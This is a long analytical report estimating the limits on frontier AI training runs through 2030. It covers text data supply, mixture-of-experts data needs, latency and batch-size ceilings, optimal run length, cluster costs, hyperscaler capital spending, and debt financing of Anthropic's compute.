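2. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12,000T.
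3. Filtering removes 80%, which leaves 2,400T.
4. Developers train on what is left ten times, for about 24,000T.

Ten passes looks too generous given Chai and Xiong's results. With five passes, the top of the range would fall to about 4e31 FLOP, still 200 times the 2e29 that Epoch AI considers feasible overall.

A larger doubt is whether visual data would improve a model's command of language or its reasoning. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training on speech and text together beat training on either alone, but says there is little research on this kind of transfer. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated the stock of images and video at 1,650T tokens, about four times Epoch AI's later estimate, and still concluded that it would not prevent a shortage. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock four times as large lasts only about a year and a half longer.

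### Do mixture-of-experts models run out of text sooner?

The 8e28 FLOP ceiling assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses less compute per token, so a run of a given size trains on more text. For example, the 5e28 FLOP run in Epoch AI's 10 GW design needs about 2,000T tokens, four times the estimated indexed web.

*Slowdown After 2028* argues that this is true of efficient mixture-of-experts training in general. Nesov relies on *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), in which Abnar, Shah and colleagues trained many such models on fixed compute budgets. When models used a smaller share of their parameters for each token, the best model had fewer active parameters and trained on more tokens. From one of their charts, Nesov estimated that a model using an eighth of its parameters needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense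 model, which uses them all, and that a model using a thirty-second needs six times as many. He multiplied these by the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3.1 to get 120 and 240 tokens per active parameter.

With r tokens per active parameter, T tokens support a run of 6 × T² ÷ r FLOP, so the ceiling falls in proportion to r:

| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Largest run on 500T tokens | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP |
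|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Compute-optimal rule | 8e28 FLOP | 820T |
| 40 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4e28 FLOP | 1,200T |
| 120 | An eighth of parameters active | 1e28 FLOP | 2,000T |
| 240 | A thirty-second active | 6e27 FLOP | 2,800T |
| 500 | Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 3e27 FLOP | 4,100T |

Other experiments support the direction of the effect. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that the best number of active parameters falls as models get sparser, at all five compute budgets tested. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that very small mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense ones at 20 tokens per active parameter but better with 5 to 20 times as much data. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted formulas for the best amount of data at each compute budget. By these formulas, a mixture-of-experts model should train on about 1.5 times as many tokens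 as a dense one at 1e20 FLOP, and about 3 times as many at 5e28 FLOP.

The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain. Abnar and colleagues used budgets of at most 1e21 FLOP, so Nesov's estimate for a 5e28 run extrapolates their results to 50 million times more compute. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that sparse models might use up the stock of training data at a tenth of the compute or less, but left this out of its estimate because the scaling of such models was poorly understood.

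A lower limit on training compute also doesn't mean a worse model. Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same 1T tokens. The sparse model performed slightly better and used less than a seventh of the compute. A developer training sparse models can therefore run out of text using much less hardware and still have a model about as good as a dense one trained on the same text.

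Epoch AI calculated that, if performance follows the formula from the Chinchilla experiments, a developer with spare chips could exceed the compute-optimal size by a factor of up to 3,000 before the benefit of further scaling fell tenfold. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that this limit comes much sooner if the developer also repeats text.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a sparse 5e28 FLOP run would need about 1,400T tokens. A developer could reach that by training on 100T tokens 14 times, though Nesov expects that to work poorly. One commenter suspected that repetition would help even less at this scale, because a dataset of 40T tokens already contains many explanations of the same facts. However, Chai and Xiong found that the number of useful passes barely changed as their models and datasets grew 16-fold. All their datasets were far smaller than 40T tokens.

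Mixture-of-experts models seem to tolerate repeated data less well than dense models. Jha and colleagues trained both with the same number of active parameters and the same total number of tokens. At 80 million active parameters, eight passes over the data did little damage to dense models, but mixture-of-experts models began to get worse at four passes and fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, which would be a problem for a design with 72T total parameters. Hiding parts of the data during training reduced the damage enough for mixture-of-experts models to outperform dense ones even beyond 64 passes, but no method made repeated text as good as fresh text.

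Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, found that sparsity made repeated data useful for longer. They used a kind of sparsity in which the model keeps changing which parameters are in use as training proceeds. This differs from the sparsity in mixture-of-experts models, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Text written by models

Models could produce as much text as developers want. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone wrote 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on model-written data works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check each answer and discard the wrong ones. In other subjects the evidence is mixed. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the problem. Epoch AI estimated that generating good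 enough data would take about as much compute as training on it, so a 2e29 FLOP run would need 4e29 FLOP in total, increasing demand for power and chips. It knew of no frontier pre-training run that had used model-written data at scale and did not include such data in its ceiling.

### What decides the answer for 2030

If the web grows as Epoch AI expects, the usable stock of public text will be about 750T tokens in 2030. That is enough to train a dense model with about 1.7e29 FLOP, just short of 2e29. A mixture-of-experts model with an eighth of its parameters active would need only about 3e28 FLOP to train on the same text, roughly what 5 GW of GB200 chips can do in 72 days. Most recent large models are mixtures of experts, so for pre-training runs much above 3e28 FLOP, public text will probably run short before hardware does.

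The shortage could come earlier. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus should be able to support a run of 1.4e28 FLOP when it is complete in 2028. That run would need about 220T tokens at 20 tokens per active parameter. At 120 tokens per parameter, it would need 530T, which is more than the whole estimated stock.

The most important assumption is therefore the number of tokens per active parameter, and nobody has published measurements of its best value near frontier scale. The next most important is whether a model learns as much from images and video as from text. If it does, and each item is worth 22 tokens, the ceiling rises well above 2e29 FLOP for dense models and to about 8e28 for sparse ones. If it doesn't, a developer can still reach 2e29 by repeating text, using more active parameters or generating data, but with less improvement per FLOP. A shortage of text, unlike a shortage of power or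 chips, mainly limits how large a run is worth paying for rather than how large a run is possible.

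## How fast can a model be trained, and how long can a run last?

A developer with enough power, chips and text still has to finish a training run while the model is worth having. Extra chips shorten a run only up to a point, because some training steps have to happen one after another. The developer can also extend the run, but after enough months a rival who started later, with better chips and methods, will overtake the developer.

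### The shortest possible run

A cluster trains a model one update at a time, and each update starts from the result of the last. Within an update, the batch passes through the model's layers in order, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse. More chips can share the work inside a layer, but they can't start layer 50 before layer 49 has finished. The shortest possible run therefore takes:

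minimum run time = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × layers × delay per layer

The delay per layer is the time that remains when so many chips share the arithmetic that it takes almost no time. Epoch AI estimated it in its 2024 study:

1. **Starting a calculation.** A layer consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine the parameters with the data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, timed them on Nvidia's A100 chip and found that even the smallest took about 4.5 microseconds (µs).
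2. **Combining the results.** When eight chips in one server share a multiplication, they need about 9.2 µs to add up their partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip connection. That makes 13.7 µs per multiplication.
3. **Repeating it.** A standard layer has four multiplications in a row, and each update goes through the layer twice. Eight multiplications take about 110 µs.

Very large runs have to split each multiplication among many servers. Epoch AI considered a grid of 2,000 chips in which each chip exchanges results with about 45 others across 16 servers. The signals pass through several network switches, so a multiplication takes about 50 µs and a layer about 400 µs.

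Today's training runs take far longer per update than the minimum possible time. A model with 100 layers needs at least 11 milliseconds per update inside one server, while Meta's updates for Llama 3.1 405B took about five seconds.

### A ceiling of 6e31 FLOP

Epoch AI used these delays to find the largest run that fits into nine months. It assumed 120 µs per layer and batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured batch size of GPT-4:

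1. A model with 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4e16 training tokens under the compute-optimal rule.
2. In batches of 60 million tokens, that makes 2.3e8 updates.
3. Nine months is 2.4e7 seconds, which leaves 0.1 seconds for each update.
4. At 120 µs per layer, 0.1 seconds is enough for about 840 layers.
5. The run takes 6 × 7e14 × 1.4e16 ≈ 6e31 FLOP.

With the longer delays between servers, Epoch AI's ceiling falls to 7e30 FLOP.

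A short derivation shows how the ceiling moves when the assumptions change. Epoch AI assumes that the number of layers grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of parameters, P. The number of updates is 20P divided by the batch size, so:

run time ∝ P × P^(1/3) × delay ÷ batch size

Solving for P gives P ∝ (batch size × run time ÷ delay)^(3/4). The run size is 120 × P², hence:

largest run ∝ (batch size × run time ÷ delay)^1.5

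Doubling the batch size or the run time raises the ceiling 2.8 times, and so does halving the delay.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept the number of layers fixed at 100, which changes the exponent from 1.5 to 2. They estimate that a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens could use at most about 2e31 FLOP. Their batches are much smaller and their run shorter than Epoch AI's, but their model also has far fewer layers. They warn that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, because any error in the batch size, the number of layers or the delay is squared.

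### How large can a batch get?

The batch size is the most uncertain input. A cluster uses each batch to estimate which changes to the parameters would improve the model. An estimate from a few tokens is noisy, so doubling a small batch improves it enough to halve the number of updates the model needs. Once the estimate is accurate, adding more tokens barely improves it.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with a formula for the number of tokens a model needs to reach a given quality:

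tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

The minimum is the number of tokens that would be enough with very small batches. Dividing the tokens by the batch size gives the number of updates:

| Batch size, relative to critical | Tokens, relative to the minimum | Updates, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
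| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and therefore twice the minimum compute. A larger batch uses many more tokens and saves few updates. A developer that is short of chips or text will therefore prefer a batch well below the critical size. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) distinguishes the critical size from the optimal size, which is smaller and gives the best final model from a fixed amount of data.

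Researchers disagree about how fast the critical batch size grows with a run's compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reasoned that a better model makes fewer errors, so it takes more tokens to tell how to improve it. If the critical size is inversely proportional to the error that training can still remove, it grows with the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek reported growth close to the cube root in 2024. However, many of its models had trained on more than 20 tokens per parameter, and Bergsma and colleagues classify its formula as one for the optimal batch size rather than the critical one.

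Bergsma and colleagues, who work at the chip company Cerebras, measured the critical size directly:

1. They trained small models at several batch sizes and on several amounts of data.
2. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of the model's prediction error against the number of training tokens.
3. From the curves, they read off how many tokens each batch size needed to reach the same error.
4. They fitted the formula above to those numbers, which gave the critical size.

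The critical batch size grew with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, and model size made no difference. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) had found almost the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training method, which makes the square-root rule more believable. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fitted a formula with separate terms for batch size and number of updates to a large set of training runs, and the formula also matches the earlier findings on critical batch size.

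*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) adds that the critical batch size rises during training. If it rises with the square root of the tokens processed so far, the best fixed batch size is two-thirds of the final critical size, so it also grows with the square root of the run's total tokens. The rise during training helps explain why Meta began with small batches and enlarged them twice.

Under the compute-optimal rule, the number of tokens grows with the square root of the run's compute. Under the square-root rule, the critical batch then grows with the fourth root of compute, so a run with a thousand times the compute could use batches about 6 times as large. The factor would be 3 under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's conjecture and 10 under DeepSeek's formula.

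Epoch AI extrapolated Bergsma and colleagues' results to 2,000 trillion training tokens to get a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for its 10 GW design. One of the largest runs in those experiments trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens (30 per parameter), 1/20,000 as many. If the critical batch size grew as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.4 over that whole range, it would be about 400 million tokens for Epoch AI's design.

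The formula from the 2024 paper gives a critical size of about 360 million tokens for the same dataset. The paper defines critical size more strictly, as the size at which a run needs 20% extra data. Under Bergsma and colleagues' formula, that size is a fifth of 1.1 billion tokens, or 220 million, so the two extrapolations differ by a factor of only 1.6.

Developers have so far used batches well below the extrapolated limits. The square-root rule gives a critical batch size of about 97 million tokens for Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, but Meta never used a batch larger than 16 million. DeepSeek's V3 used at most 63 million.

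### What larger batches do to the ceiling

Epoch AI estimated that latency limits a training run to between 2e30 and 2e32 FLOP with a fixed batch of 60 million tokens. Its headline range of 3e30 to 1e32 already assumes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's conjecture that batches grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. A batch of 220 million tokens would multiply the fixed-batch range by 7, to about 1e31 to 1e33. A batch of 1.1 billion would multiply it by almost 80, to about 2e32 to 2e34, but half the compute would go to the extra tokens.

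The same method gives the minimum time for a run of 2e29 FLOP. A dense model would have 41 trillion parameters and train on 820 trillion tokens. It would have about 330 layers if it follows Epoch AI's rule for layer count. The critical batch size would be about 700 million.

| Batch size | Updates | Minimum time, 120 µs per layer | Minimum time, 400 µs per layer | Compute lost to the large batch |
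|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 14 million | 6 days | 21 days | 8% |
| 140 million | 6 million | 3 days | 9 days | 17% |
| 700 million | 1.2 million | 13 hours | 42 hours | 50% |

A cluster that completes each update in the minimum time wastes most of its capacity, because its chips are idle much of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that an update must take about three times the minimum to keep the chips busy. Even at that pace, the slowest case in the table would take only about two months.

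Mixture-of-experts models come closer to the limit because they train on more tokens. With 120 tokens per active parameter, a 2e29 FLOP run needs 2,000 trillion tokens. At 60 million tokens per batch and 400 µs per layer, the run would take at least 37 days or so, and almost four months if it kept its chips busy. The developer could shorten the run by using larger batches, since the critical batch size grows with the dataset.

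Latency is therefore unlikely to stop a 2e29 FLOP pre-training run by 2030, even if batches stay at today's size. Reinforcement learning adds a different delay, because the cluster has to wait for long rollouts to finish.

### Faster links between chips

Chips can also sit idle because too much data has to move between them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and searched for the fastest way to divide each run among the chips. They recorded the size at which utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain:

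| Hardware | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 1e29 FLOP | 7e28 FLOP |
| All H100s joined at NVLink speed | 4e29 FLOP | 7e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed and a tenth of the delay | 5e31 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |

A run of 2e29 FLOP is ten times the first of these thresholds. The developer could complete it by adding chips, but utilization would be lower than the 40% that Meta achieved, so the run would need more power and money for the same FLOP. At the latency wall, extra chips would add no speed.

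These thresholds depend on the run's length and batch size. In the paper's simplified formula, the threshold grows with the square of the run's length, so a nine-month run could reach about 2e29 FLOP before utilization fell. If batches grew as fast as DeepSeek's formula predicts, the three-month threshold for dense models would rise to 3e33 FLOP.

Hardware has also improved since the simulation. Nvidia's GB200 racks join 72 chips by NVLink, nine times as many as an H100 server, which puts them between the first and third rows of the table. The larger groups help less with latency. In Epoch AI's formula, the 45 chips that share results would sit in about 5 racks instead of 16 servers. This cuts the delay per multiplication from 50 µs to about 42 µs and raises the latency ceiling by only a third. If all 2,000 chips could share one domain with the delay of a single server, the ceiling would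 rise from 7e30 to about 6e31 FLOP.

Network designers have other ways to reduce the delay. Direct links between all the servers would avoid the chain of switches but require much more complicated wiring. Meta says that its own communication software for Llama 3.1 saved tens of microseconds per exchange. Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little good research on how much this would reduce quality.

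### The best length for a run

A longer run allows more FLOP from the same chips and power, so a developer might seem to gain by training for years. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explain why it wouldn't. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants a model by date T. It buys its chips at date S and trains until T. If a dollar buys e^(gt) times as much effective compute at date t as it does today, the total is:

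effective compute = budget × e^(gS) × (T − S)

Effective compute counts better training methods as well as better chips. Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The derivative with respect to S is:

budget × e^(gS) × [g × (T − S) − 1]

The best run length, T − S, is 1/g, where g is the weekly rate at which chips and methods improve. Waiting one more week improves them by a fraction g but shortens the run by a week, which is a fraction 1/(T − S) of its length. The developer should stop waiting when the two fractions are equal.

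If effective compute per dollar grows fourfold a year, g is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39, and the best run length is about nine months. If it grows tenfold, g is 2.3 and the best run length is about five months.

Sevilla and colleagues calculated the best length for a training run in several cases, using growth rates from 2022. In their figures, each year a dollar bought 1.3 times as much computing, better methods added a factor of 1.7, and training budgets grew 2.8-fold.

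| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and methods | 1.2 years |
| Chips, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips later. If it can, it should start with the money it has and add chips as more money arrives. Better methods can be a reason to wait even then, because a developer mostly has to choose its methods when training begins. In May 2026, Epoch AI added the 10.2-month case, which combines budget growth and better methods.

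Using newer estimates that methods improve 3-fold and chips 1.35-fold each year, Epoch AI estimates that the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It leaves out growing budgets because it thinks developers can now add chips during a run.

The optimum is quite flat. A run of length L yields a share of the best possible result equal to gL × e^(1 − gL):

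| Run length | Fourfold annual progress | Tenfold annual progress |
|---|---|---|
| 72 days | 57% | 78% |
| 100 days | 71% | 91% |
| 6 months | 94% | 99% |
| 12 months | 94% | 63% |
| 24 months | 47% | 13% |

At fourfold progress, a developer can choose any run length between six months and a year and lose only 6%. If progress is faster, long runs become much worse and a 100-day run is nearly ideal.

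The model assumes that the developer buys its chips and has a date to meet, but developers often wait for a good result instead of stopping on a fixed day. Sevilla and colleagues answer that the largest model released in any quarter will tend to come from whichever developer started its run closest to the optimal time before release. A developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips has a reason to wait and rent a very large number for a short time just before its deadline. This is hardly possible for a frontier run, because nobody has that many idle chips to rent. OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts and pays whether or not it uses the chips, so its position is close to an owner's.

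Uncertainty further shortens the best length for a run. A developer that commits its chips for nine months can't easily adopt a better method that appears in the third month, and it loses more if the run goes wrong.

### Are runs getting longer?

The training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020 (90% interval: 1.3 to 1.5), according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 models. If that trend continues, runs would reach the 8.6-month optimum in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs would last a full year by 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036.

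The trend towards the optimum implies that frontier runs should last about seven months by late 2026. The few known lengths are shorter. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 and Grok 3 each took about 100 days, according to Epoch AI. Estimates for GPT-4.5 and the pre-training of Anthropic's Mythos are also below six months. Developers publish too little to tell whether the trend has ended, but none of these runs appears to have come close to nine months.

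Competition is a plausible reason for keeping runs short. Leading developers have released new models every few months in 2026, and a model that spends nine months in training would have to compete with several that started training after it. Epoch AI also expects competitive product cycles to favour shorter runs. A developer can combine long runs with frequent releases by continuing to improve an older model with reinforcement learning while the next one trains, but the two jobs then have to share its chips. A developer can also stop a run early, which wastes little if the model is already good enough to release.

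### Growth after runs stop lengthening

Longer runs are a one-time source of growth. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months makes it 2.6 times larger, and after that, further growth requires more computing power.

To measure the effect of longer runs, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each frontier model's cluster could have delivered in exactly one year. These one-year totals have grown 3.2-fold a year, while the compute developers actually used has grown 4.8-fold a year. Over four years, 4.8-fold growth multiplies the size of a run by about 530 and 3.2-fold growth by about 105, so the largest run would be about a fifth as large at the slower rate. The 3.2 estimate is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 2.3 to 4.3, because only 19 models have estimates of both compute and duration.

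Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or by using several sites for one run. Either way, they need more chips. The computing power used for frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold a year, barely faster than the 2.3-fold growth of Nvidia's installed chips. To grow much faster than that, frontier runs would have to take a rising share of the world's chips, which is possible for a few years at most.

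Shorter runs also need more power to reach the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's estimate that a 5 GW campus could support 2e29 FLOP by 2030 assumes a run of more than 300 days, longer than the two to nine months that the same study uses elsewhere. In 100 days, the campus could support about 7e28 FLOP. Reaching 2e29 FLOP in that time would take about 15 GW, more than five times what Microsoft's Wisconsin campus would draw at its planned size for 2028.

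## Who can pay for the largest training clusters?

A developer that found the sites and chips for a 15 GW training run would still have to pay for them, or find someone else to pay, long before the model earned any revenue.

### The price of a gigawatt

Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a 1 GW data center with Nvidia's new Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, or $32.4 billion in total, which leaves $14.6 billion for everything else.

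The table splits that remainder using an illustrative figure of $1 million per rack for the network between the racks. It also adds the cost of a gas plant with 25% spare capacity, at $3,000 per kW, for a developer that can't get grid power in time.

| Part | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks of chips | $32.4B | $162B | $324B |
| Network between racks | $3.6B | $18B | $36B |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $11.0B | $55B | $110B |
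| Gas plant | $3.8B | $19B | $38B |
| Total | $50.8B | $254B | $508B |

Other estimates of the cost per gigawatt vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion for a site with GB200 racks, while Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion. Bernstein suggested that Nvidia had later chips in mind, and rack prices have since risen. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power, so a quoted price can differ by a third depending on which measure it uses.

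Most of the recent increase comes from the racks. Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin rack at about $7.8 million, up from about $4 million for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Memory costs rose more than fivefold in a year and now make up a quarter of the rack's price, which accounts for about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase. The $9.1 million figure matches a Bernstein estimate based on high-bandwidth memory costing $53 per gigabyte in 2027, reported in Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. The memory shortage therefore limits both how many chips the industry can make and how many a company can buy with a given budget.

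### What one run costs

A cluster is used for years, but the largest training run occupies it for only a few months. Epoch AI calculates the yearly cost of a 1 GW data center by converting each purchase into annual payments that cover wear and a return on the money invested. These payments are 24% of the purchase price for chips and networks and 13% for buildings. With GB200 chips, the total is $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, staff and taxes.

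Applying the same percentages to Foxconn's prices gives $8.6 billion a year for racks and network and $1.4 billion for the building. Grid electricity adds about $0.6 billion at Epoch AI's price and average load. The total is close to $11 billion a year, so a 100-day run using the whole cluster costs about $3 billion, or 6% of the price of building it. Renting the same capacity for 100 days at the typical $10–15 million per megawatt a year would cost $2.7–4.1 billion. On 5 GW, a 100-day run would cost about $15 billion and a 300-day run about $44 billion.

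These figures depend heavily on how long chips stay useful. Epoch AI's $8.5 billion estimate rises to about $13 billion if chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Before and after the run, the cluster's owner can use it to serve customers or run experiments, or rent it to other companies. If someone had already spent $254 billion on the cluster, a developer with the revenue of OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore afford a $15 billion run.

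### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle build most of the clusters. The first four spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*). The table gives the five companies' spending plans and free cash flow, which is the cash from running the business (operating cash flow) minus capex.

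| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Q3 capex | Q3 free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200B | $220B | $79B | Negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185B | $195–205B | $51B | –$9B |
| Microsoft | $140B or more | $170B | $45B | +$19B |
| Meta | $115–135B | $135–145B | $35B | Negative |

Oracle plans to spend another $92.5 billion in its financial year to May 2027, and SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, is on course to spend about $86 billion in 2026, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

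Amazon says it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Colette Kress of Nvidia predicted in August that the five largest cloud companies would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026). Nvidia sells them chips, so it has reason to be optimistic, but Bank of America expects nearly as much, $1.16 trillion.

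From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 23% a year, while their cash capex grew about 70% a year, according to a June 2026 analysis by Epoch AI. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta almost certainly turned negative in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's figures show it falling from $150.6 billion in the year to June 2026 to $62.4 billion in the year to September. The later total replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so free cash flow was $88 billion lower in the 2026 quarter. The four companies had averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was about average, they fell roughly $36 billion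 short a year later. Including Oracle would make the shortfall larger, since its capex had already passed its operating cash flow.

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative two quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's turned negative a year earlier. Alphabet's quarter included a European fine and chip sales paid for in stock, so its free cash flow could recover for a while. The companies' combined free cash flow may also turn positive in the fourth quarter, when Amazon collects much of its cash.

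All five companies were still profitable in Epoch AI's analysis, but they now need outside money to keep increasing capital spending. They issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Meta has arranged to fund only 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent them when they are ready.

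Shareholders have started to object. Alphabet lost 12.3% of its market value, about $500 billion, in one day after its October results. Microsoft, the only one of the four with cash left over, did not fall in value.

Even so, companies of this size could pay for a 5 GW cluster. It would cost $254 billion, more than Amazon's capex for 2026. Spread over a three-year build, that is about $85 billion a year, less than an eighth of the four companies' current combined capex.

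### How Anthropic borrowed for a gigawatt of chips

Developers such as Anthropic have no comparable cash flow. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, of close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026 but still had an operating loss for the half-year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Yet in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, it had announced plans to invest $50 billion in US computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of that sum to loans that other companies took out. The loan for the chips works like this:

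1. Anthropic commits to lease more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows up to $34.5 billion. The lenders include Blackstone, several banks and, in the lead, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo.
3. The company buys the racks as they arrive and draws the loan in about 16 stages, so the debt roughly matches the equipment that secures it.
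4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the loan.

If interest averaged 6% and Anthropic made equal annual payments, the lease would cost about $8.2 billion a year. That is nearly all the revenue Anthropic was earning when it announced the plan, so the lenders were counting on its revenue to grow.

Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs and profits from their sale, agreed to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders fall into three groups, or tranches:

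| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6B | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Paid before B, with Broadcom's backing |
| A2 | $24B | 5.75% | Paid before B, with Broadcom's backing |
| B | $4.5B | 8.5% | The racks and Anthropic's payments only |

The 2.75-point gap between A2 and B is worth $660 million a year in interest on the A2 loan. Part of the gap reflects A2's place ahead of B in the order of repayment, so $660 million is an upper limit on what Broadcom's promise saves each year.

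After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The sale money goes to the A lenders first, and Broadcom pays what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay the other $15 billion owed to the A lenders, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. The A lenders would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom failed to pay.

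### Five data centers with Google's backing

Anthropic also needed data centers for the chips. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the buildings from them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. The loans average $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about the same as the building cost in the table of cluster prices, though the lowest loan per gigawatt is 42% below the highest.

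Google covers part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site in New York State, which was financed with $3.2 billion of debt, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a sum to end it. In exchange, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, the developer. The guarantee for each building starts only when its lease begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the work. They charge 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders.

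A construction delay would hurt the chip lenders too, because racks without a powered building earn nothing.

### Why lenders might keep lending

Campbell Hutcheson, who wrote Epoch AI's study, concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May. Some lent $4.5 billion with no guarantee from a supplier. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone say the $35 billion loan begins a programme to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028.

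Stock investors have since supplied more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November, more than SpaceX's initial $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). The $107 billion total would pay for about 2 GW of clusters outright, and for much more if lenders covered most of the cost.

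### Where the money could run out

The unguaranteed loan covers only 13% of the chip financing. At the same cost per gigawatt, the 20 GW programme would need up to $690 billion, and suppliers would have to guarantee about $600 billion of it to keep the same proportions. Those guarantees would be nearly three times Amazon's capex for 2026.

The suppliers are also exposed to Anthropic in several ways. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all took part in its private share sale. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google could lose on its shares, its chip and cloud sales and its rent guarantees at once, when other developers also wanted its backing.

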